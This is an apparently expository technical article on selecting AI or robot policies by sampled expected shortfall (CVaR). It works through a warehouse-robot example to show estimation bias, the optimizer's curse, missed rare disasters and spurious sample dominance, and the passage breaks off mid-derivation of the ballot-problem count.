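# Choosing AI Policies and Outputs by Sampled Tail Risk: Does Optimisation Reward Spurious Dominance?

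## What does it mean to choose by sampled tail risk?

Tail risk is the danger in the worst results of an uncertain choice, such as the one crash in thousands of safe trips. People choosing between risky options often reduce it to a single number, called a risk measure, and take the option with the lowest one. The best-known measure today is expected shortfall (ES), often called conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average loss in the worst fixed share of outcomes. It comes from finance, where the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes international standards for banks, adopted it for market risk in 2014 in place of an older measure. Engineers also want a measure like ES, which lies between the average outcome and the worst case. As Majumdar and Pavone observed in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (2017), a passenger gets little comfort from hearing that a self-driving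 car avoids crashes on average. But a car built to rule out every crash would never drive at all.

Nobody can compute the ES of a real system exactly, because nobody has the full list of its possible outcomes with their probabilities. What people have is a sample. Take a team with two policies, A and B, for steering a delivery robot through a warehouse. (A policy is a rule, usually learned, that turns what the robot senses into what it does next.) The team runs both policies through the same 20 test cases and records what delay and damage cost in each, in hundreds of dollars. In the order of the cases, the results are:

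A: 12, 3, 5, 7, 2, 4, 0, 6, 1, 3, 4, 10, 2, 5, 0, 6, 3, 1, 4, 2

B: 9, 2, 4, 6, 5, 7, 3, 5, 4, 7, 5, 7, 1, 6, 2, 3, 6, 4, 5, 1

A's average loss was 4.0 and B's was 4.6, so a team that cared only about the average would deploy A. But A's two worst losses were 12 and 10, while B's losses never exceeded 9.

### Two ways to score a tail

L is the loss, and larger values are worse. Changing the sign of a reward makes it a loss. The confidence level α is the share of outcomes left out of the tail, so at α = 0.9 the tail is the worst 10%. Value at risk (VaR) at level α is the smallest number that the loss stays at or below with probability at least α. VaR is the older measure that the Basel Committee replaced.

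For policy A, 18 of the 20 losses are 7 or less, so the sampled VaR at 0.9 is 7. For policy B, 19 losses are 7 or less but only 16 are 6 or less, so its VaR is also 7. The two policies tie because VaR is the loss at which the tail begins and does not depend on how large the losses beyond it are. Majumdar and Pavone give an extreme example at α = 0.7. One option has a loss of 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the other has a loss of 1, 1.99 or ten billion with the same probabilities. Choosing by VaR selects the second option, because its VaR is 1.99 and the first option's is 2.

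VaR amounts to the smallest loss in the worst cases. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, proposed to take the average loss in those cases instead. For any distribution, that average is

ES_α(L) = 1/(1 − α) × ∫ VaR_u(L) du, with u running from α to 1.

ES is the mean of all the VaRs from level α upwards. On a sample of T losses, the integral becomes the average of the worst (1 − α)T losses. With T = 20 and α = 0.9, that is the average of the worst two. Policy A's sampled ES is (12 + 10)/2 = 11 and policy B's is (9 + 7)/2 = 8, so the team deploys B if it chooses by sampled ES.

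The loss 7 occurs three times among B's results, but only one of these belongs in the worst 10%. Averaging every loss at or above VaR would include all three and give (9 + 7 + 7 + 7)/4 = 7.5, which is the average of the worst 20%. In *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (2002), Acerbi and Tasche showed that this shortcut agrees with ES when losses vary continuously but can fail when the distribution has jumps, and the distribution of a finite sample consists entirely of jumps. The definition that Besbes and Rieger use in *How Risky Is Your Data-Driven Policy?* (2026) also prevents this error by counting only as much of the probability at the cutoff as is needed to fill the tail.

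A second route to the same number has made ES easy to optimise. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, proved that

ES_α(L) = min over t of { t + E[(L − t)⁺] / (1 − α) },

where (L − t)⁺ is the amount by which the loss exceeds t, or zero if it does not. Here t is a trial cutoff. Raising it by one unit adds 1 to the first term and lowers the second by P(L > t)/(1 − α). The two effects balance where the probability of exceeding t equals 1 − α, which is at VaR, and there the expression equals the cutoff plus the average excess over it: the mean of the tail.

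With 20 equally likely cases and α = 0.9, the expression becomes t + ½ × Σ(Lᵢ − t)⁺. For policy A:

- t = 6 gives 6 + ½(6 + 4 + 1) = 11.5
- t = 7 gives 7 + ½(5 + 3) = 11
- t = 10 gives 10 + ½(2) = 11
- t = 12 gives 12 + 0 = 12

The minimum is 11, the same as the average of the worst two losses. Every t from 7 to 10 gives this minimum, and the smallest of these, 7, is A's VaR, so the minimisation gives both measures. For policy B, only t = 7 minimises the expression, and the minimum is 7 + ½(2) = 8.

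Rockafellar and Uryasev first proved the formula for continuous losses and then extended it, in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, to discrete distributions and finite samples. The formula is useful in practice because we can minimise over t and the decision together. If the loss is a convex function of the decision, so is the whole expression, and for a portfolio the sampled problem reduces to a linear programme, which standard software solves quickly even when it is large. An optimiser can therefore quickly search an enormous range of options for the lowest sampled ES.

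### What coherence demands

A risk measure could be any rule that turns a distribution into a number. In *Coherent Measures of Risk*, Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999) set out four properties that a sensible risk measure should have, and called a measure with all four coherent. Majumdar and Pavone interpret these properties for robots. They imagine an agency that demands a deposit from a robot's owner before the robot may operate. If the robot's random costs are L, its risk is the size of the deposit, ρ(L).

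Monotonicity requires that if L ≤ M in every outcome, then ρ(L) ≤ ρ(M). A robot that costs no more than another in any outcome must not need a larger deposit. The mean plus the variance, a popular score, violates this requirement. In Majumdar and Pavone's example, one controller costs 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability, and a second costs 2, 2, 3 or 4 in the same four situations. The first never costs more, but it scores 3.75 and the second scores 3.4375, because the first controller's costs are more spread out.

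Translation invariance means that ρ(L + c) = ρ(L) + c, so adding a fixed fee of c to the random costs raises the deposit by exactly c. The standard deviation lacks this property because a fixed fee leaves it unchanged.

Positive homogeneity requires that ρ(bL) = bρ(L) for b ≥ 0. Doubling every cost doubles the deposit, so switching from dollars to cents cannot change a ranking. The mean plus the variance also fails this condition, because doubling the first controller's costs raises its score from 3.75 to 10 rather than 7.5.

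Subadditivity requires that ρ(L + M) ≤ ρ(L) + ρ(M). Running two robots together needs a deposit no larger than the sum of their separate deposits, because one may do well while the other does badly. VaR breaks this rule, as Kisiala (2015) shows in *Conditional Value-at-Risk* with an example of two investments and three scenarios. Each investment loses 1,000 in a different scenario of probability 0.04, and neither loses anything in the third, which has probability 0.92. At α = 0.95 each has a VaR of 0, because a 4% event fits inside the 5% tail that VaR leaves out. Held together, they lose 1,000 with probability 0.08, so their VaR is 1,000. ES is 800 for each investment and 1,000 for the pair, which is less than the sum of 1,600.

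Sampled ES has this property because neither policy can do worse on the two cases with the highest combined loss than on its own worst two cases. Acerbi and Tasche show this in one line of algebra. If the warehouse runs both policies side by side, the worst combined losses are 12 + 9 = 21 in case 1 and 10 + 7 = 17 in case 12. Their average is 19, which equals A's 11 plus B's 8. Running both policies gives no reduction here because A and B have their worst losses in the same cases.

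The discussion paper *Subadditivity re–examined* studied violations of subadditivity in theory and by simulation, found VaR subadditive in most practical applications, and concluded that coherence alone is no reason to adopt a more complicated measure. Majumdar and Pavone also question whether subadditivity suits robots. A humanoid may have one cost for leaning and another for looking away from its target, but it cannot do the two tasks separately, so the sum of two separate deposits has no clear meaning. These are fair objections to treating subadditivity as a strict requirement, but VaR still does not account for the size of extreme losses, which is why A and B tied at 7.

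### The worst case among the cases drawn

Coherent measures have a common structure that matters a great deal once the data are a sample. Akella, Dixit and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Aware Robotics*, state it as a representation theorem: every coherent risk measure is a worst-case expected loss,

ρ(L) = max over Q in a set 𝒬 of E_Q[L].

Each Q is a reweighting of the original probabilities, and the set 𝒬 determines the measure. If 𝒬 contains only the original probabilities, the result is the plain average. Enlarging 𝒬 makes the measure more pessimistic.

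For ES, the set contains every reweighting that multiplies no outcome's probability by more than 1/(1 − α). In the warehouse test each case starts with weight 1/20, and at α = 0.9 the cap is ten times that, or ½. The most pessimistic reweighting for policy A puts ½ on the loss of 12 and ½ on the loss of 10, which again gives 11. *Revisiting adversarial training for the worst-performing class* (2023) describes a procedure that sorts the losses from the worst down and gives each the maximum weight until the total reaches one. This also works when the tail is not a whole number of cases. At α = 0.93 the tail holds 1.4 of the 20 cases, so the loss of 12 receives weight 1/1.4 ≈ 0.71, the loss of 10 receives the remaining 0.29, and the ES is about 11.4. *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Incomparable Spaces* (2026) shows that when the tail holds a whole number n of cases, it is enough to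 compare plain averages over all groups of n. At α = 0.9, the sampled ES is therefore the highest average among the 190 possible pairs of cases.

Machine-learning researchers like this reading because it protects groups that nobody has labelled. If 1 − α is close to the smallest user group's share of the data, ES is an upper bound on the average loss of the worst-served group, as *Just Train Twice* (2021) argues.

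However, Akella and colleagues state the theorem with the condition that P = 0 implies Q = 0, meaning that an outcome with zero probability before reweighting also has zero probability afterwards. This is harmless under the true distribution, but in a sample every outcome that was not drawn has probability zero, so the "worst case" is only the worst among the outcomes that were drawn.

Suppose policy B drives into a shelf in one delivery out of fifty, with a loss of 100, and its other losses follow the pattern of the 20 test cases. The chance that 20 independent runs include no crash is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. B's true ES at 0.9 is about 26.6, because crashes make up a fifth of the tail. Its sampled ES is 8, and no permitted reweighting of the 20 recorded losses can raise it above that. If A's true losses match its sample, the team has deployed B even though A is much safer.

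### Picking one option, or blending several

The chosen option therefore has two ES values. In-sample ES is its score on the data used to choose it, and out-of-sample ES is its score under the true distribution or on fresh data. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) defines both for every candidate that a learning algorithm might select. The optimism gap is out-of-sample ES minus in-sample ES. For the flawed policy B, it is 26.6 − 8 = 18.6.

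Even when a team scores a single policy, its sampled tail risk can differ from its true tail risk, because a small sample is a rough guide to a tail. Choosing among many options adds to the problem because the option with the lowest score is more likely than the others to owe its score to luck, a tendency known as the optimizer's curse. How much luck can affect the choice depends on what the chooser is free to do.

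One possibility is a menu, a finite list from which the team picks exactly one item. A and B form a menu of two. Versions of a model saved at different points in training, or several candidate answers to the same prompt, form a longer one. Choosing from a menu doesn't involve adding up losses across options, so subadditivity matters little and monotonicity is the most important axiom.

The other possibility is a mixture, a weighted combination of options with weights that sum to one. If half the orders go to robots running A and half to robots running B, the loss in each case is the average of the two losses, and the sampled ES is 19/2 = 9.5. (Tossing a coin to decide which policy runs everything is different, because the loss is then either A's or B's, not the average.) Even two options allow infinitely many mixtures. In finance the weights can also be negative, since an investor who sells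 borrowed shares holds a negative amount of them and gains when their price falls. Rockafellar and Uryasev ruled this out in their test portfolio of large-company shares, government bonds and small-company shares, but many portfolio problems permit it. Negative weights have no obvious equivalent for policies running in a warehouse.

### When one option seems to win everywhere

A lucky result is most convincing when one option beats another across the entire sample. Suppose the team had stopped after the first four cases and had also tested a third policy, C.

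| Case | Loss of A | Loss of B | Loss of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 9 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 7 | 6 | 2 |

B does better than A in every row, which is case-by-case sample dominance. Kondor and Varga-Haszonits define it the same way for portfolios in *Feasibility of Portfolio Optimization under Coherent Risk Measures* (2008). One portfolio dominates another on a sample if its return is at least as high in every observation, and dominates strictly if its return is also higher in at least one.

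C does worse than A in cases 2 and 3, so it does not dominate A case by case. But sorted from worst to best, C's losses are 9, 6, 4 and 2, and A's are 12, 7, 5 and 3. C does better at every rank, which is sample dominance rank by rank. Dominance case by case always implies dominance rank by rank, but the reverse is not always true, as C shows.

Sampled ES depends only on the sorted losses. B and C have the same four losses in a different order, so they receive the same score at every confidence level, and neither can score worse than A at any level. When choosing from a menu, rank-by-rank dominance is therefore enough for one option to score better than another. For mixtures with negative weights, the pairing of losses also matters. Weight 2 on B and −1 on A produces losses of 6, 1, 3 and 5, which are better than B alone in all four cases. The same weights on C and A produce −4, 15, 7 and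 −3, and the loss of 15 is a sign of risk that is absent from the first combination's losses.

B does better in all of the first four cases, but A does better in 11 of the remaining 16. B's rank-by-rank dominance also disappears over all 20 cases, since A's fourth-worst loss is 6 and B's is 7. Dominance that holds in a sample but not in the true distribution is called spurious dominance. The team could not have told from the first four rows whether B's dominance was spurious.

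Whether optimisation rewards spurious dominance is therefore two questions. The first, which arises even with a simple menu, is whether picking the lowest sampled ES favours options that were lucky in the sample, and by how much their true tail risk then exceeds their sampled score. The harm on a menu is limited, because the worst possible result is choosing the worst item. The second question is whether, in a mixture, an optimiser can keep adding weight to a lucky option without limit, and how much data it takes to prevent this. It arises because the optimiser can put ever more weight on the apparent winner and ever more negative weight on the apparent loser, and Kondor and Varga-Haszonits proved that a coherent measure can have no minimum when one portfolio strictly dominates another.

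## How far off is the estimate, and what does picking the lowest one add?

If the warehouse team commits to one policy before seeing any data, runs it through T independent cases and computes its sampled ES, the result is too low on average. It also varies considerably between samples, and for most smooth loss distributions this variation is a larger problem than the bias.

### One option, fixed in advance

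The downward bias follows from Rockafellar and Uryasev's minimum formula. Let g(t) be the expression that the formula minimises, where t is the trial cutoff, and let ĝ(t) be its sampled version, which replaces the expectation with an average over the T cases. The true ES is the minimum of g, and the sampled ES is the minimum of ĝ. The proof has three steps.

1. For any fixed t, ĝ(t) is an average over independent cases, so its expected value is g(t).
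2. Let t* be the true VaR, where g reaches its minimum. In every sample min ĝ ≤ ĝ(t*), because a minimum over all cutoffs cannot exceed the value at one of them.
3. Taking expectations gives E[min ĝ] ≤ E[ĝ(t*)] = g(t*), which is the true ES.

The estimate fits its cutoff to the same losses it then averages, which already involves a small amount of selection. The expected minimum of the sampled function is therefore at most the minimum of its expectation.

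The bias can be large. For example, if the loss is 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, the worst 10% of outcomes are all losses of 1, so the true ES at α = 0.9 is 1. With ten cases, the sampled ES is the largest loss, which is 0 if all ten cases go well. This happens with probability 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35, so the sampled ES averages 0.65. It averages 0.88 with 100 cases and 0.96 with 1,000. No sample can produce a score above 1, so no overestimates offset the underestimates.

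With smooth losses the bias shrinks much faster. Near its minimum, g is roughly a parabola with curvature f/(1 − α), where f is the probability density of the loss at VaR. The sampled function has a random slope at t*, with variance α/((1 − α)T). Its minimum is therefore about slope²/(2 × curvature) below its value at t*, a drop that averages α/(2Tf). For a standard normal loss at α = 0.95, f is about 0.103 and the bias is about 4.6/T. That is 0.046 with 100 cases and 0.005 with 1,000, against a true ES of about 2.06.

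The random error is bigger. Hong, Hu and Liu (2014), in *Monte Carlo Methods for Value-at-Risk and Conditional Value-at-Risk*, give its large-sample size: the sampled ES is approximately normal around the true ES, with standard error

sd((L − VaR)⁺) / ((1 − α)√T).

This holds if the loss has a positive, continuously differentiable density near VaR and the excess over VaR has a finite variance. The formula uses the true VaR, which the team has to estimate. Since g is flat at its minimum, a small error in VaR hardly changes the result, and Hong and colleagues show that the remaining error is of order (log T)/T. But *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* proves that when almost no losses fall near VaR, an arbitrarily small change in the distribution can move VaR by a fixed amount.

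For a standard normal loss at α = 0.95, VaR is 1.6449 and the density there is 0.10314. The calculation is short:

- True ES = 0.10314/0.05 ≈ 2.06.
- Mean of (L − VaR)⁺ = 0.10314 − 1.6449 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0209.
- Mean square of (L − VaR)⁺ = (1 + 1.6449²) × 0.05 − 1.6449 × 0.10314 ≈ 0.0156.
- Standard deviation = √(0.0156 − 0.0209²) ≈ 0.123.
- Standard error of sampled ES = 0.123/(0.05√T) ≈ 2.47/√T.

The mean of the same losses has a standard error of 1/√T, so the team needs about six times as many cases (2.47² ≈ 6.1) to estimate ES as accurately as the mean. At α = 0.99, the standard error of ES rises to about 4.59/√T, and the team needs about 21 times as many cases.

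With 100 cases at α = 0.95, the standard error is about 0.25, five times the bias. With 1,000 cases, it is about 0.08, and the bias is negligible by comparison. If the team is considering only one policy, and that policy has smooth losses, they can mostly ignore the bias and focus on the noise.

"Bias" has a second meaning in this literature. Pitera and Schmidt, in *Unbiased estimation of risk* (2016), treat the estimate as capital and ask whether the position is acceptable once that capital, which is random because it comes from a sample, has been added. By this test the usual estimators of VaR and ES are biased in finite samples, though Pitera and Schmidt prove for several of them that the bias disappears as the sample grows. Besbes and Rieger also count the randomness of the data as part of the risk. Their sample-risk premium is the amount by which a learning procedure's tail risk, measured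 over training samples and outcomes together, exceeds the average tail risk of the actions it selects. Both quantities are true risks, so the premium can be positive even when every selected action is optimal and no risk has been underestimated.

### What the published bounds guarantee

A standard error is a large-sample approximation, and computing it exactly requires knowing the distribution that the team is trying to learn about. A concentration bound is stricter because it limits the probability that an estimate is off by more than a given amount at any sample size, but it requires an assumption about the losses.

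The simplest assumption is that losses lie within known limits. Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function*, give such a bound for agents that plan several steps ahead without seeing the full state of the world. For a single step without discounting, it reduces to this: with probability at least 1 − δ,

ES ≤ sampled ES + R × √(5 ln(3/δ) / ((1 − α)T)),

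where R is the distance between the smallest and largest possible loss. Suppose R = 100, α = 0.95, T = 1,000 and δ = 0.05. The term after the plus sign is then 64. A team with a sampled ES of 8 could certify only that the true ES is at most 72. A hundred times as much data would bring the margin down to 6.4.

One tighter version, from *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (2020), essentially replaces the range under the square root with the ES itself, which helps when even the bad losses are small compared with the worst possible one. The true ES is unknown, but the bound can be rearranged to use only the sampled value. Another, published by Thomas and Learned-Miller in 2019, does not require continuous losses, unlike an older bound by Brown. Their upper bound on ES needs no lower limit on the loss, but it does depend on the worst possible loss. Their paper originally stated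 that it needed no upper limit either, a claim Thomas withdrew in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata* (2020).

For losses without a known limit, the assumption has to be about how quickly large losses become rare. *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (2018) covers losses whose tails fall off at least exponentially, but bounds the error in one direction only. That is not enough for ranking options, because a bad option can win by scoring too low and a good one can lose by scoring too high. Prashanth, Jagannathan and Kolla (2019), in *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation*, proved a two-sided version. For small ε, the chance that the sampled ES misses by more than ε is at most

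6 exp(−cTε²(1 − α)² / (2(σ² + VaR²))),

where σ describes the spread of the losses and c is a constant that depends on the distribution. The bound therefore shows how the error shrinks with more data, but a team that does not know c cannot turn it into a number.

Heavier tails weaken the guarantee. When E|L|ᵖ is finite only for some p between 1 and 2, Prashanth and colleagues use an estimator that discards observations above a limit, which rises slowly as data accumulate. The exponent then contains ((1 − α)ε) to the power p/(p − 1) instead of 2. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* gives a comparable rate for ordinary sampled ES, with error proportional to T^(−(p−1)/p)/(1 − α), and proves that no method can improve on this rate without further assumptions. At p = 1.5 the error shrinks with the cube root of T, so halving it takes eight times as much data, compared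 with four times at p = 2.

Each of these results requires the team to supply a number that the sample doesn't contain, either the largest possible loss or a limit on a moment. A warehouse engineer may well know the largest possible loss, because the damage a robot can do is limited to the building, but for many other systems the number would be a guess.

### The lowest of many scores

Suppose the team now tests N policies and deploys the one with the lowest sampled ES. Smith and Winkler (2006) named the resulting error in *The Optimizer's Curse*, which is about decision analysts who estimate the value of each alternative and recommend the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is right on average, the estimate for the recommended alternative is too high on average.

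Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, proves this with two inequalities, and the proof works equally well for losses. Let b be the policy with the lowest true ES and c the policy with the lowest sampled ES. The true ES of c is at least that of b, because b is the best. The sampled ES of c is at most that of b, because c won. Subtracting one from the other,

(true ES − sampled ES) for c ≥ (true ES − sampled ES) for b.

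The left side is the optimism gap, and the inequality holds in every sample. Policy b does not depend on the data, so the right side averages to the downward bias in the estimate for a single fixed option, and that bias is never negative. Smith and Winkler assumed unbiased estimates, but sampled ES is biased downward, the same direction as the optimiser's curse, so its bias adds to the gap.

Smith and Winkler describe equally good options as in a sense the worst case, because the scores then differ only by luck. In this case, if the errors are normal and independent, the winner looks better than it is by an average of 0.56 standard errors with two options, 0.85 with three, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten.

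The distance from the mean to the lowest of N normally distributed scores grows slowly, roughly as √(2 ln N) standard deviations. A normal variable falls more than x standard deviations below its mean with a probability of about e^(−x²/2), ignoring a factor that matters less as x grows. Out of N scores, about N × e^(−x²/2) fall that low. This count equals one when x = √(2 ln N), so the lowest score tends to lie about that many standard deviations below the mean.

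A short argument turns this rough location into a ceiling. Let M be the largest amount, in standard errors, by which any of the N scores falls below its true value. For any s > 0,

e^(sE[M]) ≤ E[e^(sM)] ≤ N × e^(s²/2),

since e^(sM) cannot exceed the sum of the N separate exponentials. Taking logarithms gives E[M] ≤ (ln N)/s + s/2, and s = √(2 ln N) makes the right side equal to √(2 ln N). Nothing here requires the errors to be independent.

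When all policies have standard normal losses, each has a true ES of 2.06 at α = 0.95, and the normal approximation gives the following averages. They leave out the small bias in each individual score.

| Number of policies N | Winner's luck in standard errors | √(2 ln N) | Lowest sampled ES, T = 1,000 | Lowest sampled ES, T = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.06 | 2.06 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.48 | 2.00 | 1.85 |
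| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 | 1.94 | 1.68 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 1.87 | 1.44 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 | 1.81 | 1.26 |

With 100 policies and 1,000 cases each, the winner scores about 1.87, so its tail risk looks 9% lower than it is. With 100 cases each, it scores about 1.4, and its tail risk looks about 30% too low. The 100-case result is only approximate. Each score is then an average of just five losses, and such averages stray further upwards than downwards, so the lowest will not fall quite as far as a normal curve suggests. The separate bias of 0.046 has the opposite effect.

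The table also shows that the gap depends far more on the number of cases than on the number of policies. It grows by less than a third when the number of policies rises from 100 to 1,000, but more than triples when the number of cases falls from 1,000 to 100.

The same problem arises with measures other than ES. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2025) describes it for rules that assign treatments to patients or customers. An evaluation method can be unbiased for any one rule fixed in advance and still give too favourable an estimate for a rule found by optimising that estimate. ES widens the gap mainly because its standard error is larger. For normal losses, the whole gap is 2.47 times as large as when choosing by the mean.

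### Which option the luck favours

So far all the scores have been equally noisy. In practice, a team may test some policies on far more cases than others, and the policies' tails differ. The lowest score then tends to belong to one of the noisiest options, because a noisy score can be far too high or far too low, and picking the lowest score favours those that are too low.

Suppose 100 policies all have the same true ES of 2.06, and the team has tested 90 of them on 1,000 cases each and the other ten on only 100 each. The lowest score will typically be about 1.87 among the 90 and about 1.68 among the ten. Under the normal approximation, one of the ten poorly tested policies has the lowest score overall about nine times out of ten, although they make up only a tenth of the policies.

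Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, works out an extreme case in which the highest of ten estimates wins an auction and one bidder knows the true value exactly. That bidder wins only if all nine others guess too low, which happens about one time in 500. Similarly, if a team picks the policy with the lowest estimated tail risk, a policy whose risk it knows exactly would almost never beat nine equally good policies whose risk it has to guess.

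Testing every policy the same amount does not remove the problem. The standard error depends on how much the losses beyond VaR vary, so two policies can have the same true ES but very different amounts of noise in their estimates. One may have many moderately bad outcomes and the other a few enormous ones. In most samples the second will look better, because the enormous losses will be missing or underrepresented. Choosing the policy with the lowest estimate can therefore favour those with rare catastrophic losses, which the rule is meant to avoid.

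Correlation between the errors makes the winner's estimate less over-optimistic on average. Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two equally good alternatives, whose estimates are each too high or too low by the same amount with equal probability. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too good 75% of the time, so the winner looks better than it is on average. If the two errors always coincide, the winner's estimate is equally likely to be too good or too bad, and the average error is zero.

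More generally, suppose every pair of scores has correlation ρ and all scores have the same standard error. Each error then has a part shared by all options and a part specific to that option. The shared part moves every score equally, so it can't affect which option wins, and it averages to zero. The specific parts have a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ) standard errors, so the gap is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.75 the gap halves, and the winner among 100 policies with 1,000 cases each scores about 1.96 instead of 1.87.

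The warehouse team ran A and B through the same 20 cases, which is an easy way to create such correlation if the cases that are hard for one policy are also hard for the other. But the shared error remains, so if the 20 cases were unusually mild, every policy's score is too low. The team then learns which policy is better but not how dangerous it is. Negative correlation, which arises when one policy does well on the cases where another does badly, makes the gap larger.

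### The disaster that nobody drew

The normal approximation fails altogether when most of the tail risk comes from an event that the sample will probably miss, such as policy B's crash into the shelf. Suppose ten policies have standard normal losses, except that each causes a disaster with a loss of 1,000 in one delivery out of 1,000. The team tests each policy on a separate set of 500 independent cases and scores it at α = 0.95.

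Disasters make up one fiftieth of the worst 5%, so the true ES of every policy is about 0.02 × 1,000 + 0.98 × 2.07, or 22. The sampled tail contains 25 cases, so a policy scores about 2 if its sample has no disaster, 42 if it has one, and 82 if it has two. No policy will score near 22. Over many samples the scores average about 22, so the downward bias is slight, but the typical score is far too low because the chance of seeing no disaster in 500 cases is 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61.

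A team with one policy thus has a 61% chance of being badly misled. A team that picks the lowest of ten scores is almost certain to be misled, because it avoids this only if each of the ten policies shows at least one disaster. The probability of that is 0.39¹⁰, which is less than one in 10,000. Otherwise, the team picks a policy that shows no disasters. On average, six of the ten show none.

Suppose we add an eleventh policy that never causes a disaster but has slightly worse ordinary losses, with a true ES of 2.5. It is by far the safest of the eleven, but picking the lowest estimate will almost always select a policy with a true ES of 22 instead. This is because the policies whose samples contain no disasters have estimates close to 2, with a standard error of about 0.11 on their ordinary losses.

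Reporting a standard error, the usual safeguard, doesn't help. The true standard error of each score is about 28, since a single disaster moves the score by 40. But a team that estimates the standard error from a sample with no disasters gets 0.11, and would report a sampled ES of 2.06 that looks precise. The bound for limited losses does allow for the disaster, but with R = 1,000 and T = 500 it adds about 900 to the score, which makes it useless for choosing between options.

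More cases help, but the number needed depends on how rare the disaster is, not on α. The team needs about 3,000 cases for a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-1,000 event at least once, and about 5,300 per policy for a 95% chance that all ten policies reveal theirs. If the same conditions trigger the disaster in all ten policies and the team tests them on the same cases, the disaster will appear either in none of them, with probability 0.61, or in all of them. Choosing among the ten then no longer makes the team more likely to miss the disaster, but a team that drew only harmless cases will still prefer any of them to the eleventh.

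A single observation decides the outcome in this example, and for some heavy-tailed losses this can happen with any amount of data. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* constructs pairs of options where one has a strictly lower true ES, but adding or removing one observation reverses the choice with probability at least of order T^(1−p)/(ln T)². Here p, between 1 and 2, is the highest power of the loss that has a finite mean. The probability falls as T grows, but much more slowly than the exponential rate possible with lighter tails.

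### When picking the lowest is still right

Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse makes the estimate too optimistic but does not by itself make the decision bad. When all 100 policies are equally good, the team that picks the lowest score gets a higher tail risk than estimated, but the same tail risk as if it had picked at random.

If the options really differ, selection brings a benefit and the disappointment shrinks. Smith and Winkler simulated three alternatives whose true values lie a distance Δ apart, with estimates that have a standard error of 1. Their 2006 paper contained a mistake that made the disappointment look too small, and Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, replaced the figures:

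| Distance Δ between true values, in standard errors | Expected disappointment, in standard errors | Chance of choosing the best |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The original figure for the disappointment at Δ = 1 was 0.22, less than half the corrected one. So over a wide middle range, the choice is usually right but the winner's score is still far from its true value.

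Arbuzov's formula extends this to more options. The average overstatement is the standard error of a single score, times the expected maximum of N standard normal draws, times √(1 − λ), where λ is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences. Suppose that 100 policies have true ES values spread normally around 2.06 with a standard deviation of 0.078, and that each score also has a standard error of 0.078, as it would with 1,000 cases. Then λ is one half. The winner scores about 0.28 below the average policy, but half of that advantage is luck, so its true ES is about 1.92. That is 0.14 higher than its score, but still 0.14 lower than the average for a policy picked at random.

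The scores are still a good guide to the order of the policies here, because they are all equally noisy. Correcting for luck would pull each score towards the average by the same proportion, so the lowest would stay lowest. If some scores were noisier than others, a correction could change which policy comes out lowest, but only if the team knew which scores were noisier.

A long menu also makes the worst case only mildly worse when tails are reasonably light. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* bounds how much worse the chosen option can be than the best one on the menu, and the bound depends on the number of options, N, only through ln(4N/δ). At δ = 0.05, with losses whose variance is close to finite, going from ten options to 1,000 raises the bound by about 30%. Pariente and Indelman also find that searching over actions adds only a logarithmic factor to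 their bounds.

A team most needs enough data to tell apart the options that are nearly tied. Prashanth and colleagues studied this problem for a fixed number of test runs. Their procedure tests all the options equally, drops the one with the highest sampled ES, divides the next batch of runs among the rest, and continues until one is left, so it spends few runs on clearly bad options. For light-tailed losses, the chance of ending with the wrong option falls exponentially with the total number of runs, at a rate that depends on the gaps in true ES. When the gaps are small, halving all of them quadruples the number of runs needed for the same guarantee. Mistakes between nearly tied options also do the least harm, since the team gives up only the small difference between them. The gap between the ten disaster-prone policies and the safe eleventh is enormous, but a team with 500 cases still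 almost always selects a disaster-prone one, because the disaster is missing from most of the samples.

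## How often does an option dominate by chance, and what does a coherent measure do with it?

Policy B did better than policy A in each of the first four warehouse cases, and then worse in 11 of the remaining 16. Runs like the first four are fairly common. Suppose A and B are equally good, with losses drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. In any one case, B has the lower loss with probability ½, and ties have probability zero. B therefore has the lower loss in all T cases with probability 2^−T, which is 1 in 16 for four cases and about one in a million for 20. The probability that either policy dominates the other is twice as high.

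The calculation still holds if both policies face the same cases. A hard case may raise both losses, but if neither policy has an advantage, each is still equally likely to have the lower loss. If B is worse and beats A in only 40% of cases, it still has a 0.4⁴ ≈ 2.6% chance of beating A in all of the first four. Its chance of beating A in all 20 is about one in 90 million.

### Dominance at every rank

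Rank-by-rank dominance happens by chance much more often. To calculate how often, we can sort all 2T losses from worst to best and record only which policy each came from. With T = 2, the resulting list might be AABB or ABBA. Because the losses are drawn independently from one distribution, all C(2T, T) possible lists are equally likely, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n.

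B's worst loss is lower than A's worst if the first A comes before the first B, B's second-worst is lower than A's if the second A comes before the second B, and so on. So B dominates at every rank exactly when the Bs never outnumber the As at any point in the list, reading from the worst end. Mathematicians know this as the ballot problem, because it also gives the chance that one of two candidates with equal totals never trails during the count. It is easiest to count the lists that fail:

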